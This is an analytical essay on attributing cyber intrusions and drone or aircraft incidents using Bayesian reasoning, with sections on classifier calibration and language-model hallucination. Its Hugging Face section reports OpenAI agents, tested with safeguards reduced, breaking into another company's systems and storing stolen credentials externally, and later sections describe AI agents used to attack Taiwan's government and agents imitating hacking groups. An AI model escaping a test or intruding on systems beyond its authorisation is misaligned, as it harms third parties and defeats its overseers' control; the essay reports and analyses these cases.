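Suppose an intrusion could be the work of state A, state B or criminals, or it could be an accident, such as hacking software that escaped onto the internet during a test. To keep the arithmetic short, this list leaves out causes nobody has thought of. Based on past cases and the political situation, an analyst assigns prior probabilities of 50 percent to state A, 20 percent to state B, 25 percent to criminals and 5 percent to an accident.

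The analyst then finds a tool linked to state A. The chance of finding it is 0.6 if A is responsible and 0.1 under each of the other explanations. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.30 for A, 0.02 for B, 0.025 for criminals and 0.005 for an accident. These add up to 0.35, so the probability that A is responsible is 0.30 / 0.35, or about 86 percent.

Now suppose that AI makes it easy to imitate State A. State B and criminals use A's tool, or a convincing copy, in 40 percent of their operations. The tool or a copy also turns up in 20 percent of accidents, because testers like to imitate well-known groups. State A behaves as before.

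| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of the tool | Posterior | Likelihood with cheap imitation | Posterior with cheap imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 50% | 0.6 | 86% | 0.6 | 61% |
| State B | 20% | 0.1 | 6% | 0.4 | 16% |
| Criminals | 25% | 0.1 | 7% | 0.4 | 20% |
| Accident or escaped test | 5% | 0.1 | 1% | 0.2 | 2% |

The same tool now raises the probability that A is responsible by only 11 percentage points, to 61 percent. Most of that 61 percent comes from the analyst's suspicions before finding the tool. If the analyst had started with B at 50 percent and A at 20, finding this easily imitated tool would leave B as the leading suspect at 47 percent, with A at 28, even though the tool is A's.

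Suppose the analyst then learns that the intruder ignored the customer records and copied only the answers to a test of AI hacking skills. An AI that escaped during a test might do this half the time, and a state or a criminal gang perhaps once in a hundred operations. If imitation is easy, this evidence raises the probability of such an accident from 2 percent to 51 percent and lowers A's to 31 percent.

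An analyst who had left accidents off the list would give them zero probability and put A at 63 percent both before and after the discovery, because the target is an equally strange choice for either state or for criminals.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems and carried out many thousands of actions. The company did not know who was responsible or which model the agent ran on. It suggested that the agent used either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone could download.

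On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had breached Hugging Face's systems while it was testing their hacking skills with some of their safeguards reduced. By then, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The two companies had made the connection the day before. OpenAI's technical report gives the sequence:

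- On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its data.
- On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its research network. Its staff had no reason yet to connect this with Hugging Face.
- On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in. Its investigators had also come across the same outside account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

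The agents had found some of their credentials publicly exposed online, so two separate intruders could conceivably have obtained the same ones. Separate intruders would be much less likely to also share a storage account and leave traces of the same server. Each company had collected its records before the two compared them, so the match was close to independent confirmation.

The choice of targets had been an earlier clue. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the intruder was browsing cybersecurity datasets instead of looking for anything a human attacker could sell, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. Hugging Face later reconstructed the intrusion and found that the only customer content the agent had accessed was five datasets that appeared connected with the test. These targets made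 ordinary criminals unlikely suspects. A spy agency might have wanted the datasets, though, and would have been a natural suspect for anyone who had not thought of an escaped test.

In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier asked readers to imagine the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model, and wrote that it "would be an international crisis". That seems right, and better technical evidence would not necessarily have prevented the crisis. Matching credentials can show whose system carried out an intrusion, but not whether anyone ordered it. If a Chinese company had offered the same records and the same explanation of an escaped test, American officials would have had to ask whether Beijing would use that excuse for a real operation. If a guilty government would claim an escaped test half the time, and an innocent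 company would always admit to one, the admission only doubles the odds of an accident, raising a 5 percent chance to about 10 percent.

People readily believed OpenAI because hardly anyone thought it had a motive to attack Hugging Face. It also helped that the companies could talk to each other. Even so, five days passed between the public disclosure and the public answer. During a crisis, a government might have had to decide how to respond within that time.

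### The attack on Taiwan's government

In the same month, hackers used AI agents to break into Taiwanese government systems. Blanchard and Satter (2026), in *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*, report that the Ministry of Digital Affairs said the attack came from overseas and that it had fully investigated the sources. Its statement did not mention China. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports that the ministry did not disclose where the attack came from.

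Dream, an Israeli security company, had published its own account a day earlier. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports that Dream had found an online archive of nearly 1,400 files from the operation, and calls the attackers suspected Chinese hackers. The attackers had taken more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream named no group. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*, its main clue was that the internal status reports used simplified Chinese characters, which are standard in mainland China, while analysis of the targets used the traditional characters of Taiwan.

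This clue is easy to forge, because an operator can tell an AI agent to write its reports in any script. The attackers also built their system from OpenClaw and Hermes, two open-source frameworks that anyone can download. The targets are better evidence. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* notes that the sequence, from a government portal to the nuclear safety agency and then the energy sector, fits Chinese intelligence's past targets in Taiwan. But Tenable warns that the attribution rests on Dream alone, and Dream declined to share its data with Reuters.

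Most of the case against China therefore comes from the prior. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day on key infrastructure in 2025. Most of these must be automated probes, which are a poor guide to serious break-ins, and the bureau had to attribute them to China before counting them as Chinese. Any mistakes in past attributions carry over into the prior for the next case. China is still the obvious suspect, because it wants to know a great deal about Taiwan's government and few other states would go to this trouble.

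Taipei may have been unsure who did it, or it may have known and preferred not to say. Naming a culprit is partly a political decision, since it can expose an intelligence source and create pressure to respond. Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan similarly argued in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015) that attribution depends on the political stakes as well as on forensic skill.

### How well machines name the culprit

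In *AURA*, Rani and Shukla (2025) tested whether language models can name the group behind an attack. They gave their system a library of 2,199 reports by security companies and then asked it about 30 newer ones. For each newer report, the system received details such as techniques, malware names and dates, looked up similar passages in its library and picked a group from more than 150. The researchers switched off its web search so that it couldn't look up the answer.

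GPT-4o was the most accurate model on a first guess, naming the right group in 63 percent of cases and the right country in 87 percent. With two guesses, it reached 73 percent for the group and 93 percent for the country. Some of its mistakes confused groups from the same country. In one case the system chose the wrong North Korean group. In another it ranked APT29 ahead of APT28, but both are Russian, so the error would matter little to a government deciding whether to protest to Moscow.

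These scores are uncertain and may overstate the models' ability. With only thirty cases, a score of 63 percent is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 46 to 78 percent. Each model had three attempts at each case, and one correct answer counted as a success. The case details came from reports written after analysts had already decided who was responsible, and some malware is so closely associated with one group that its name nearly gives away the answer. The answer key was the security companies' own attributions, so the test measured agreement with human experts, who may themselves have been fooled. Current models would probably score higher than these, which date from 2024, but their scores would still only measure agreement with those experts.

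A system like this also tends to name a group even when the real culprit is missing from its training data. Williams, Sobey and Karafili (2026) tested this in *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience*. They first trained an ordinary classifier on malware from 12 groups, and its precision, the share of its attributions that were correct, averaged 91 percent. Then they removed one group at a time from the training data but kept its malware in the test, and average precision fell to 78 percent. When they removed the Gorgon Group, which researchers suspect is based in Pakistan, precision fell to 54 percent, and the classifier attributed much of the group's malware to two Russian groups.

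Williams and colleagues trained separate classifiers for each group and had the system give no answer when none of the classifiers was confident. In their hardest test, 87 percent of the samples came from 60 groups missing from the training data. The system named no culprit for 94 percent of those samples, and the researchers report a precision of 92 percent.

Although the system's reported precision was 92 percent, roughly 35 percent of the names it gave were bound to be wrong because they were for malware from groups it had never seen. The test had 5,615 samples from unseen groups, and the system wrongly attributed 6 percent of them, or about 337. The test also had 904 samples from known groups, and the system gave an answer for 70 percent of those, or about 633. The reported precision is probably higher than these figures imply because it is a weighted average that also counts correctly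 declining to answer.

In an easier test, only 27 percent of the samples came from unseen groups. The system again gave no name for 94 percent of them, but this time the ones it did name made up only about 3 percent of all the names it gave. This is the base-rate problem from the sensor example. Anyone using such a system needs to know how often new groups turn up, but nobody can count undiscovered groups.

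### What imitation leaves intact

Balassone and colleagues instructed AI agents to behave like five well-known Russian, Chinese and North Korean hacking groups, using the groups' public profiles, and had them attack practice networks defended by other AI agents. The attackers got deep into the network in 10 of 20 runs. In those runs, between 55 and 80 percent of their techniques, depending on the group, also appeared in the real group's profile.

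The researchers' percentages don't quite support their conclusion that imitation is now good enough to undermine attribution based on techniques. The percentages measure overlap with a published list, and an analyst might not be fooled by a 70 percent overlap. Known groups also have many techniques in common, so some overlap would occur without imitation. In the early stages, the agents all used the same few techniques whichever group they were playing, and they differed only once they had got further in. An analyst who caught them early would have had little basis for naming any group, which is a problem for attribution even if nobody is trying to deceive.

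The imitations also had gaps. None of the agents used tailored phishing emails to get in, wrote custom malware, encrypted their communications or tried to cover their tracks, although the real groups are known for these techniques. In most successful runs, the agents came up with the same unscripted trick, whichever group they were imitating. Quirks like this might help an analyst recognise an AI model, but that may not reveal who was using it, since a model can have millions of users. Better agents will probably close some of these gaps.

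Other kinds of evidence are harder to imitate because they don't come from a public profile. Custom malware may contain code that only one group possesses. Infrastructure has a history, as the domain from the 2016 election intrusions did. Secret intelligence can come from inside the attacker's own organisation. The choice of target is also evidence, because an imitator still has to go after what it wants. Cris Thomas, a security researcher, told Reuters that a person had to pick the victim and set the objective in the Taiwan attack.

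In the worked example where imitation is easy, the probability that state A was responsible was 61 percent after the analyst found A's tool. Suppose the analyst also finds that the intruder used a server from one of A's operations three years ago. If such a server would turn up in 20 percent of A's operations and 1 percent of anyone else's, the probability for A rises to 97 percent. But that is far too high if state B has taken over A's servers, as Turla did with the Iranians'.

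### Spying or preparing to attack

Identifying the government behind an intrusion doesn't establish its intent. Ben Buchanan argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that a defender usually can't tell whether an intruder has come to spy or to prepare an attack. The title refers to the security dilemma, the idea in international relations that the steps one state takes to protect itself can make another state less safe, and that the other may respond in kind.

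It can be hard for a defender to tell whether an intruder is spying or preparing an attack. Sabotaging a power grid can take months of preparation inside the network, so a state that wants to be able to do it in a crisis has to break in during peacetime. States also break into foreign networks for defensive reasons, for example to learn what another country's hackers are planning. In both cases, the intruder steals passwords, maps the network and sets up a way to return. Access used to copy files may later be used to delete them, so the defender has to consider that possibility even if the intruder's government has no such plan. Buchanan thinks the resulting fear can drive escalation, though whether cyber operations escalate in practice is a separate question.

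Hackers preparing an attack can look like spies for months. Before hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine on 23 December 2015, they had been inside the power companies' networks for at least six months, stealing passwords and learning how the systems worked. Someone who had discovered them that summer might reasonably have taken them for spies.

Sometimes the choice of target makes an intruder's purpose clearer. In February 2024, American agencies announced that a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt critical infrastructure. They argued that its targets and behaviour did not fit ordinary spying. A water utility, for example, has few secrets worth stealing, so an intruder who stays there quietly for years is probably not there just to spy. China denied involvement.

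Suppose that 2 percent of foreign intrusions into power companies are preparations for an attack and the rest are spying. Intruders steal passwords about equally often in both cases, so finding that an intruder has stolen some leaves the probability of attack preparation at about 2 percent. Suppose also that intruders move into the computers that control the electricity in 60 percent of preparations and 5 percent of spying operations. Finding that an intruder has done this raises the probability to about 20 percent.

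The agents in Taiwan scanned the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies for weaknesses. These scans would help someone steal documents or plan a blackout, and the people who ordered them may not have decided which they wanted to do.

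## Identifying drones and other robotic forces, and reading their purpose

OpenAI and Hugging Face had days to compare their records, but an air-defence crew may have a minute to identify an aircraft that is miles away and appears only as a symbol on a screen. The crew may kill people on its own side or passengers in an airliner if it shoots by mistake, or lose the base it is guarding if it fails to shoot an attacker.

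### From a track to a label

A track is the record a radar builds of one moving object, including its position, height, speed and direction. The crew or its software labels each track as friend, hostile or unknown. The quickest evidence usually comes from identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ship, aircraft or ground station sends a radio signal and a transponder on the aircraft being identified replies with a code. Some codes are encrypted so an enemy can't copy them. Civil air traffic controllers use other codes to follow airliners.

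A correct encrypted reply is very strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder is also silent. Crews therefore also consider whether the aircraft is climbing or diving, whether it is following a known air route, and whether it is emitting the radar signals of a particular type of warplane.

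According to MIT Technology Review, computers in the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, do much of this work and show their conclusions to the crew as icons. An icon alone doesn't show how uncertain the classification was.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq and killed both crew members. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the software's criteria covered the many such missiles available worldwide, and that the Tornado met those criteria as it began to descend. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the threat from Iraq.

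The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, possibly because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

The software also used the missing reply as one of its criteria for classifying missiles. If the crew took the missing reply as confirmation of the label on their screen, they counted the same evidence twice. They had about a minute to decide, and their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, which encourages automation bias. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

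Eleven days later, Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). This time the system had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that encrypted IFF had "performed very poorly" in the war and in many training exercises. The panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

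The panel's figures show that such errors can matter even when they are rare. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, but they also engaged two friendly aircraft by mistake. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the error rate was about 1 in 20,000 flights. Yet those two mistakes made up 18 percent of the crews' eleven engagements, a share that the US Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. With so few enemy missiles and so many friendly flights, reducing that share to 1 percent would have required an error rate of about 1 in 450,000.

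### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing about 290 people. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the plane took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both civil and military aircraft used, and the captain fired seven minutes later.

The Tornado's IFF had failed to reply, but in the Iran Air case the equipment showed a reply that the airliner had not sent. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), a console briefly displayed a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The operator had left the equipment aimed at the area around the airfield instead of tracking the airliner with it, so it may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. He announced an F-14, and the air-defence team kept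 that label even though the code never reappeared and the airliner was sending a civil code throughout.

The inquiry listed ten civilian flights scheduled from Bandar Abbas that day and eight F-14 patrols from there over the previous eight days. On those figures, a plane leaving the airfield was about ten times as likely to be an airliner as an F-14. Suppose the console showed the military code for 80 percent of F-14s and, by mistake, for 1 percent of airliners. Seeing the code would then raise the probability of an F-14 from about 9 percent to about 89 percent. Labeling the plane an F-14 was a reasonable first guess, especially in the middle of a battle.

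The ship's recordings show the plane climbing steadily, which should then have cast doubt on its identification as an F-14. If one in ten F-14s heading for the ship would climb like that, and nearly every airliner on this route would, the probability of an F-14 falls to 44 percent. But the sailor relaying the track's details reported that the plane was descending. If a sailor would report a descent for half of attacking F-14s and 2 percent of airliners, the probability rises to 99.5 percent instead.

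The captain's air-warfare adviser could have checked the height on the console in front of him but relied on the sailor's reports. A medical team that studied the crew suggested that the sailor, under stress, had perceived what he expected an attacking fighter to do.

Two senior officers who reviewed the findings disagreed about how much these errors mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive. He argued that the captain would have had to treat an unidentified plane much as he would an F-14, and that an attacker could disguise itself by using a civil code or flying along an airline route.

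Crowe was right that the captain had less than five minutes and that the plane had not answered repeated warnings. But together, his arguments leave an airliner almost no way to identify itself except by answering the radio. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the region's Oman control centre in one week that July, so a rule that relies so heavily on the radio would eventually lead to another airliner being hit.

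Crowe had also given the public the Pentagon's first account, in which the plane was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that the inquiry contradicted him on all three points. A government that has to respond to such an incident may at first have only the account of the crew that made the mistake.

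### Small drones and Tower 22

Evidence that identifies jets fairly well is much less useful for small drones. Most carry no military transponder, so an unanswered IFF query barely changes the odds that a drone is hostile. Their size and speed can make them look like birds on radar. A camera can pick out a quadcopter, but if both sides buy the same commercial model, the picture won't show whose it is. Flight plans can help if friendly units report their own flights.

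Harmless drones are also very common. A White House spokesman said in December 2024, during a wave of sightings around New Jersey, that the United States had more than a million registered drones and that thousands flew lawfully on any given day. Fortune (2024) reported that the FBI had received more than 5,000 reports of sightings and that officials thought about 100 deserved further investigation. *FBI's New Jersey Drone Scare Investigation Has No Suspects* (Altman, 2025) reported that a month later the FBI had no suspects and had recovered no drones. The sightings at Langley Air Force Base in Virginia are harder to dismiss. Drones, some about 20 feet long, repeatedly flew over the base in December 2023. According to Task & Purpose, months of investigation did not establish who flew them or whether the operators meant harm.

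On 28 January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers and wounded more than 70 other people at Tower 22, an outpost in Jordan. The first explanation, in AP's *Enemy drone that killed US troops in Jordan* (2024), was that the defenders might have mistaken it for an American drone returning at the same time. The Washington Post (2025) later obtained the Army's investigation, which found that the crew had not assessed the approaching object as a threat.

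About 90 minutes before the attack, an intelligence report warned that militias were discussing a drone strike. At 5:31 a.m. an unknown object appeared on the screen, approaching from the south, and the explosion came four minutes later. When the object appeared, the crew were watching an American drone land, and their surveillance camera was pointed at it. Soldiers on watch told investigators that they had noticed only two objects, which they took for birds or thought too distant to matter. The radars could not classify objects as drones, and the Army had turned down a request for a better radar.

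The two accounts imply different remedies. A better way of recognising American drones would help a crew that confuses them with enemy ones, but not a crew that is looking elsewhere. The enlisted soldier in charge that night did not need to know what the object was to order everyone to take cover, but investigators found that the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions".

### Where to set the alarm

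Automatic alarms could relieve a tired crew of watching every object on radar, but someone still has to decide how suspicious an object must be to set off an alarm. Suppose a base's radar follows 10,000 unidentified objects a year, of which 20 are attack drones and the rest are birds, hobby drones and friendly aircraft. Software scores how suspicious each object is from 0 to 100, and an alarm sounds if the score reaches a level the commander has chosen.

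| Alarm level | Attacks detected | Missed attacks | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| 70 | 16 | 4 | 100 | 14% |
| 50 | 19 | 1 | 1,000 | 2% |

Lowering the level from 90 to 70 detects six more attacks a year but adds 95 false alarms, or about 16 for each extra attack detected. Lowering it again to 50 detects three more attacks, with 300 more false alarms for each. If the alarm only sends people to a shelter, 16 false alarms per attack might be acceptable, but at 50 soldiers would run to a bunker about three times a day and would probably start ignoring the alarm. If the alarm fires a missile, even a level of 90 may be unacceptable, because some of its five false alarms a year could be friendly aircraft.

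Only better evidence reduces both kinds of error at once, such as evidence from a radar that can tell a propeller from beating wings. But a trial with equal numbers of drones and birds makes such equipment look more reliable than it will be at a base where birds far outnumber drones. A buyer needs to know how many false alarms the equipment raises per day at a real site, and armed forces seldom publish that figure. The Patriot figures from 2003 are unusual because they include both the mistakes and the amount of friendly traffic.

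Decoys and swarms make both errors more common because they use up the defenders' time and ammunition. Suppose 40 drones approach, of which 10 carry explosives and 30 are cheap decoys that look the same on radar. If the defenders have 12 interceptors that never miss and choose targets at random, they will on average destroy three armed drones and let seven through.

Time is also limited. If checking a track takes 30 seconds and the drones are four minutes away, one crew can check eight of the 40. It needs a default for the other 32. If the default is to hold fire, armed drones get through. If it is to shoot, the crew will also hit any friendly aircraft among them, and there may be several because a base sends up its own fighters during a raid.

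### Mistakes in the 2026 Iran war

Both errors occurred in Kuwait within a day. On the morning of 1 March 2026, soldiers at Port Shuaiba had been sheltering for more than two and a half hours when loudspeakers announced that it was safe to come out. About 20 minutes later, an Iranian drone came through the roof of their command post and killed six of them. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) reports that radar had not detected the drone and no alarm had sounded. It was a jet-powered Shahed that dived vertically, according to News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 US troops in Kuwait evaded air defenses* (2026). Since no sensor produced a track, changing the alarm level would not have helped. The absence of radar detections before the all-clear was no better evidence of safety than the absence of ground-radar detections had been for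 Petrov.

The next morning, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members ejected safely. A Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles at the jets after they appeared on local radar, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification*. The attacks were a good reason to think that an unknown jet was more likely than usual to be Iranian, but they were also why so many American jets were in the air.

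On 4 December an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* reports Central Command's preliminary finding that another American aircraft had wrongly targeted it, following Iranian drone and missile threats. News' *US military probes possible friendly fire in F-16 crash* (2026) cites an official who told the New York Times that a second F-16 may have locked onto the jet while it was trying to intercept a cruise missile. American forces had made a similar mistake in the region in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18, according to AP's *F-16 crashed in the Mideast after ‘incorrect targeting’ by another US aircraft* (2026).

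Central Command took two days to announce its finding. *F-16 downed near Strait of Hormuz in 'friendly fire' incident* (Pavithran, 2026) reports that, in the meantime, the Pentagon at first considered an Iranian missile a likely cause, and an Iranian news agency said Iran's air defences had shot the jet down, then withdrew the story. The Iranian report was weak confirmation of the Pentagon's suspicion, because Iranian media had an incentive to claim credit for downing an American fighter regardless of who had hit it. But an American official who wanted to retaliate in the first hours could have cited the report as an Iranian admission.

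### Nineteen drones over Poland

Russian drones flew into Poland during an attack on Ukraine on the night of 9 September 2025. Poland recorded 19 crossings and shot down at least three drones with allied help, according to The Kyiv Independent. Van den Berg and Stijnman (2025) add in *Testing the Threshold* that about a dozen drones got past NATO's fighters and that a missile from a Polish F-16 may have hit a house.

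Nobody seriously disputed that the drones were Russian, but the allies disagreed in public about whether Russia had sent them into Poland on purpose. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said it was deliberate. President Trump said it could have been a mistake, while Russia called the accusations "groundless" and said it had not planned to hit targets in Poland (The Washington Times, 2025). Three days after the incursion, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Russia's intent was still unclear (Fenbert, 2025, *US not sure Russia deliberately launched drones into Poland, Rubio says*).

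Poland's main argument was the number of drones. Its deputy foreign minister told the UN Security Council that 19 violations over seven hours could not be an accident, as Sydorenko (2025) recounts. This argument depends on whether the drones strayed independently. Suppose Russia launched 400 drones that night and each had a separate 1 percent chance of wandering into Poland. About four would do so, and the chance of 19 or more would be less than one in ten million. But if jamming along the border sent 5 percent of them off course into Poland, about 20 would cross. The number is therefore strong evidence against unrelated faults, but it does very little to rule out a shared fault such as jamming.

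Radio Moldova's *Polish officials deny Russian drones entered by mistake* (2025) reports that officials also pointed out that at least one drone was heading for the airport at Rzeszów, a hub for military aid to Ukraine. This is weaker evidence of intent than it sounds. If each stray drone has a 5 percent chance of heading towards some important site, the chance that at least one of 19 will do so is 62 percent. Several drones converging on Rzeszów would be much harder to explain as an accident.

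The public evidence doesn't justify Tusk's certainty that the incursion was deliberate, though it may well have been. Single Russian drones had strayed into Poland since the start of the full-scale war, so 19 in one night was a sharp increase, and Russia had reasons to test NATO's response. Poland may also have had better evidence that it did not publish.

### Reading intent from a machine

The Arms Control Association's *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland* reports that three Russian MiG-31 fighters entered Estonian airspace later that month and stayed for 12 minutes. Their intent is easier to judge than the drones', because pilots can usually tell roughly where they are, and three crews are unlikely to get lost together for that long. Pilots can also hear a warning and turn back, so their response is evidence of their intent. A drone following a preset route will carry on after a warning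 whether its owner is hostile or careless.

A crew's behaviour can still mislead a defender, as the Iran Air pilots' silence did. But a government that sends a pilot risks a death or a capture, so it has much more reason to be careful about borders than one that sends a cheap drone. Drones' low cost also makes them useful for testing a neighbour's defences, so a careless crossing can look like a deliberate probe.

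If investigators recover the drone's memory from the wreckage and find a programmed route across Poland, somebody almost certainly sent it there. If the programmed route stayed over Ukraine, jamming or a fault is more likely. Software that chooses its own route complicates this, because a drone might cross a border without a fault, outside interference or an order. Its memory might show that it mistook one river for another, but not whether its owners knew about the problem and launched it anyway.

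Each explanation calls for a different response. A defender whose own jamming is pushing drones over the border can change the jamming. If a drone has a fault, the defender should warn the owner and perhaps demand compensation. If the drone's software is to blame, the defender can press the owner to program a wide margin around the border. A deliberate incursion may call for sanctions, reinforcements or a threat of force. Threatening force over a jammed drone might also persuade the owner to fly farther from the border, but the owner could take the threat as unprovoked.

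Shooting down a drone that endangers people makes sense in all four cases, so NATO did not have to settle Russia's intent that night. A NATO source said that the incursion appeared deliberate but that the alliance was not treating it as an attack (Bondarieva and Mazurenko, 2025, *NATO not treating Russian drone incursion into Poland as attack on Alliance*). Secretary General Mark Rutte called Russia's behaviour reckless "whether it was intentional or not" (AFP, 2025, *NATO condemns 'Russia's reckless behaviour' after Poland drone incursion*). Two days later he announced a new air-defence mission along the alliance's eastern flank, which would be useful against both stray drones and drones sent deliberately.

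## How far to trust an assessment made by a machine

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 saw an icon that did not show how doubtful the software's label was. Many newer classifiers, programs that sort images or radar tracks into categories, attach a score between 0 and 1 to each label. A drone detector might label an object an attack drone with a score of 0.95. The true chance that the object is an attack drone may be far lower than 95 percent, though an operator will naturally read the score that way.

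### What a score of 0.95 means

A classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples until it usually gives the correct label the highest score. A formula then scales the scores to add up to 1, as probabilities do, but this does not make them accurate. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Chuan Guo and colleagues, 2017) found that large modern image classifiers were much too confident, while a small one from the 1990s was about right. For one modern network, scores and accuracy differed by an average of about 17 percentage points.

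Engineers can measure the gap between the classifier's scores and the actual frequencies by running it on objects they have already identified. If 200 objects in such a test score about 0.95 and 150 of them are attack drones, a score of 0.95 corresponds to a 75 percent chance in that test. The classifier is then poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities don't match how often they prove true.

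The Brier score puts a number on the damage. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the object was an attack drone and 0 if it wasn't. Lower is better, and stating 50 percent every time scores 0.25. For these 200 objects, stating 0.95 gives:

0.75 × (1 − 0.95)² + 0.25 × (0 − 0.95)² ≈ 0.23

Nearly all the penalty at 0.95 comes from the 50 objects that were not attack drones. Stating 0.75 instead lowers the score to about 0.19.

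The simplest correction is to report 75 percent whenever the classifier gives 0.95. Guo and colleagues recommended temperature scaling, which corrects every score with a single number, called the temperature. With two categories, the method converts a score to odds and takes a root of them. A score of 0.95 is odds of 19 to 1, and a temperature of 2.7 turns these into 19^(1/2.7), or about 3 to 1, which is 75 percent. The same temperature turns a score of 0.99 into 85 percent. Engineers choose the temperature that best fits their test results, which cut the network's 17-point gap to about one point. The correction doesn't make the classifier better at telling drones from birds, because it leaves the objects ranked in the same order.

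### When the correction stops working

The corrected figure holds only for objects like those in the test. Suppose half the test objects were attack drones, so the prior odds were even. The score raised those odds to 3 to 1, so its likelihood ratio is 3. At the base described in the previous section, only 20 of 10,000 unidentified objects a year were attack drones, so the prior odds were 1 to 499. The same score there gives odds of 3 to 499, a probability of 0.6 percent.

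An engineer who knows the new base rate can make that adjustment quickly. But no formula helps when the objects change, for instance when the enemy brings in a new drone or snow covers the ground. Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) by gradually distorting the images they gave to classifiers. Temperature scaling worked well on clean images, but as the distortion grew, the classifiers' accuracy fell more than their confidence scores did.

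The remedy is to collect data on new outcomes, which is hard in a war. A crew may never find the wreckage of an object it shoots at, and an object it ignores usually flies away unidentified. Some projects may not try to collect this data. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that officials from ten Pentagon AI projects answered a survey for a GAO report of October 2026, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

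An opponent can deliberately create conditions that a machine was not trained for. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes how engineers spent six days training a detector on Marines walking around. On the seventh day, all eight Marines who tried to reach the detector unnoticed succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres and two hid under a cardboard box. The detector had learned to recognise people walking, whereas a human guard would have been suspicious of the box.

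Other tricks leave an object looking normal to people. In 2017, Anish Athalye and colleagues printed a plastic turtle with a surface pattern that made an image classifier label it a rifle from most angles. Engineers can train a classifier to resist such patterns, but CSET warns that the known methods tend to worsen its performance in some other way. Calibration doesn't prevent deception either, because it describes an average over past objects, and the adversary chooses which objects to send because they score low.

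### Language models and invented facts

Unlike a classifier, whose mistakes are limited to a fixed list of labels, a language model writes free text a fragment at a time, choosing each fragment to fit the words so far. This works well when the model has learned the relevant facts or has been given them. Otherwise, it may invent a serial number that fits the sentence as well as a real one would. NIST, the US standards institute, warned in 2024 that such systems can make false statements with apparent confidence, as Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* reports. Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's first chief technology officer, thought it best to treat them as a "crazy, drunk friend", according to Fortune (2024).

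When a model writes that it is 95 percent confident, that figure is generated like the rest of its output. Only comparing such figures with outcomes can show whether they are reliable.

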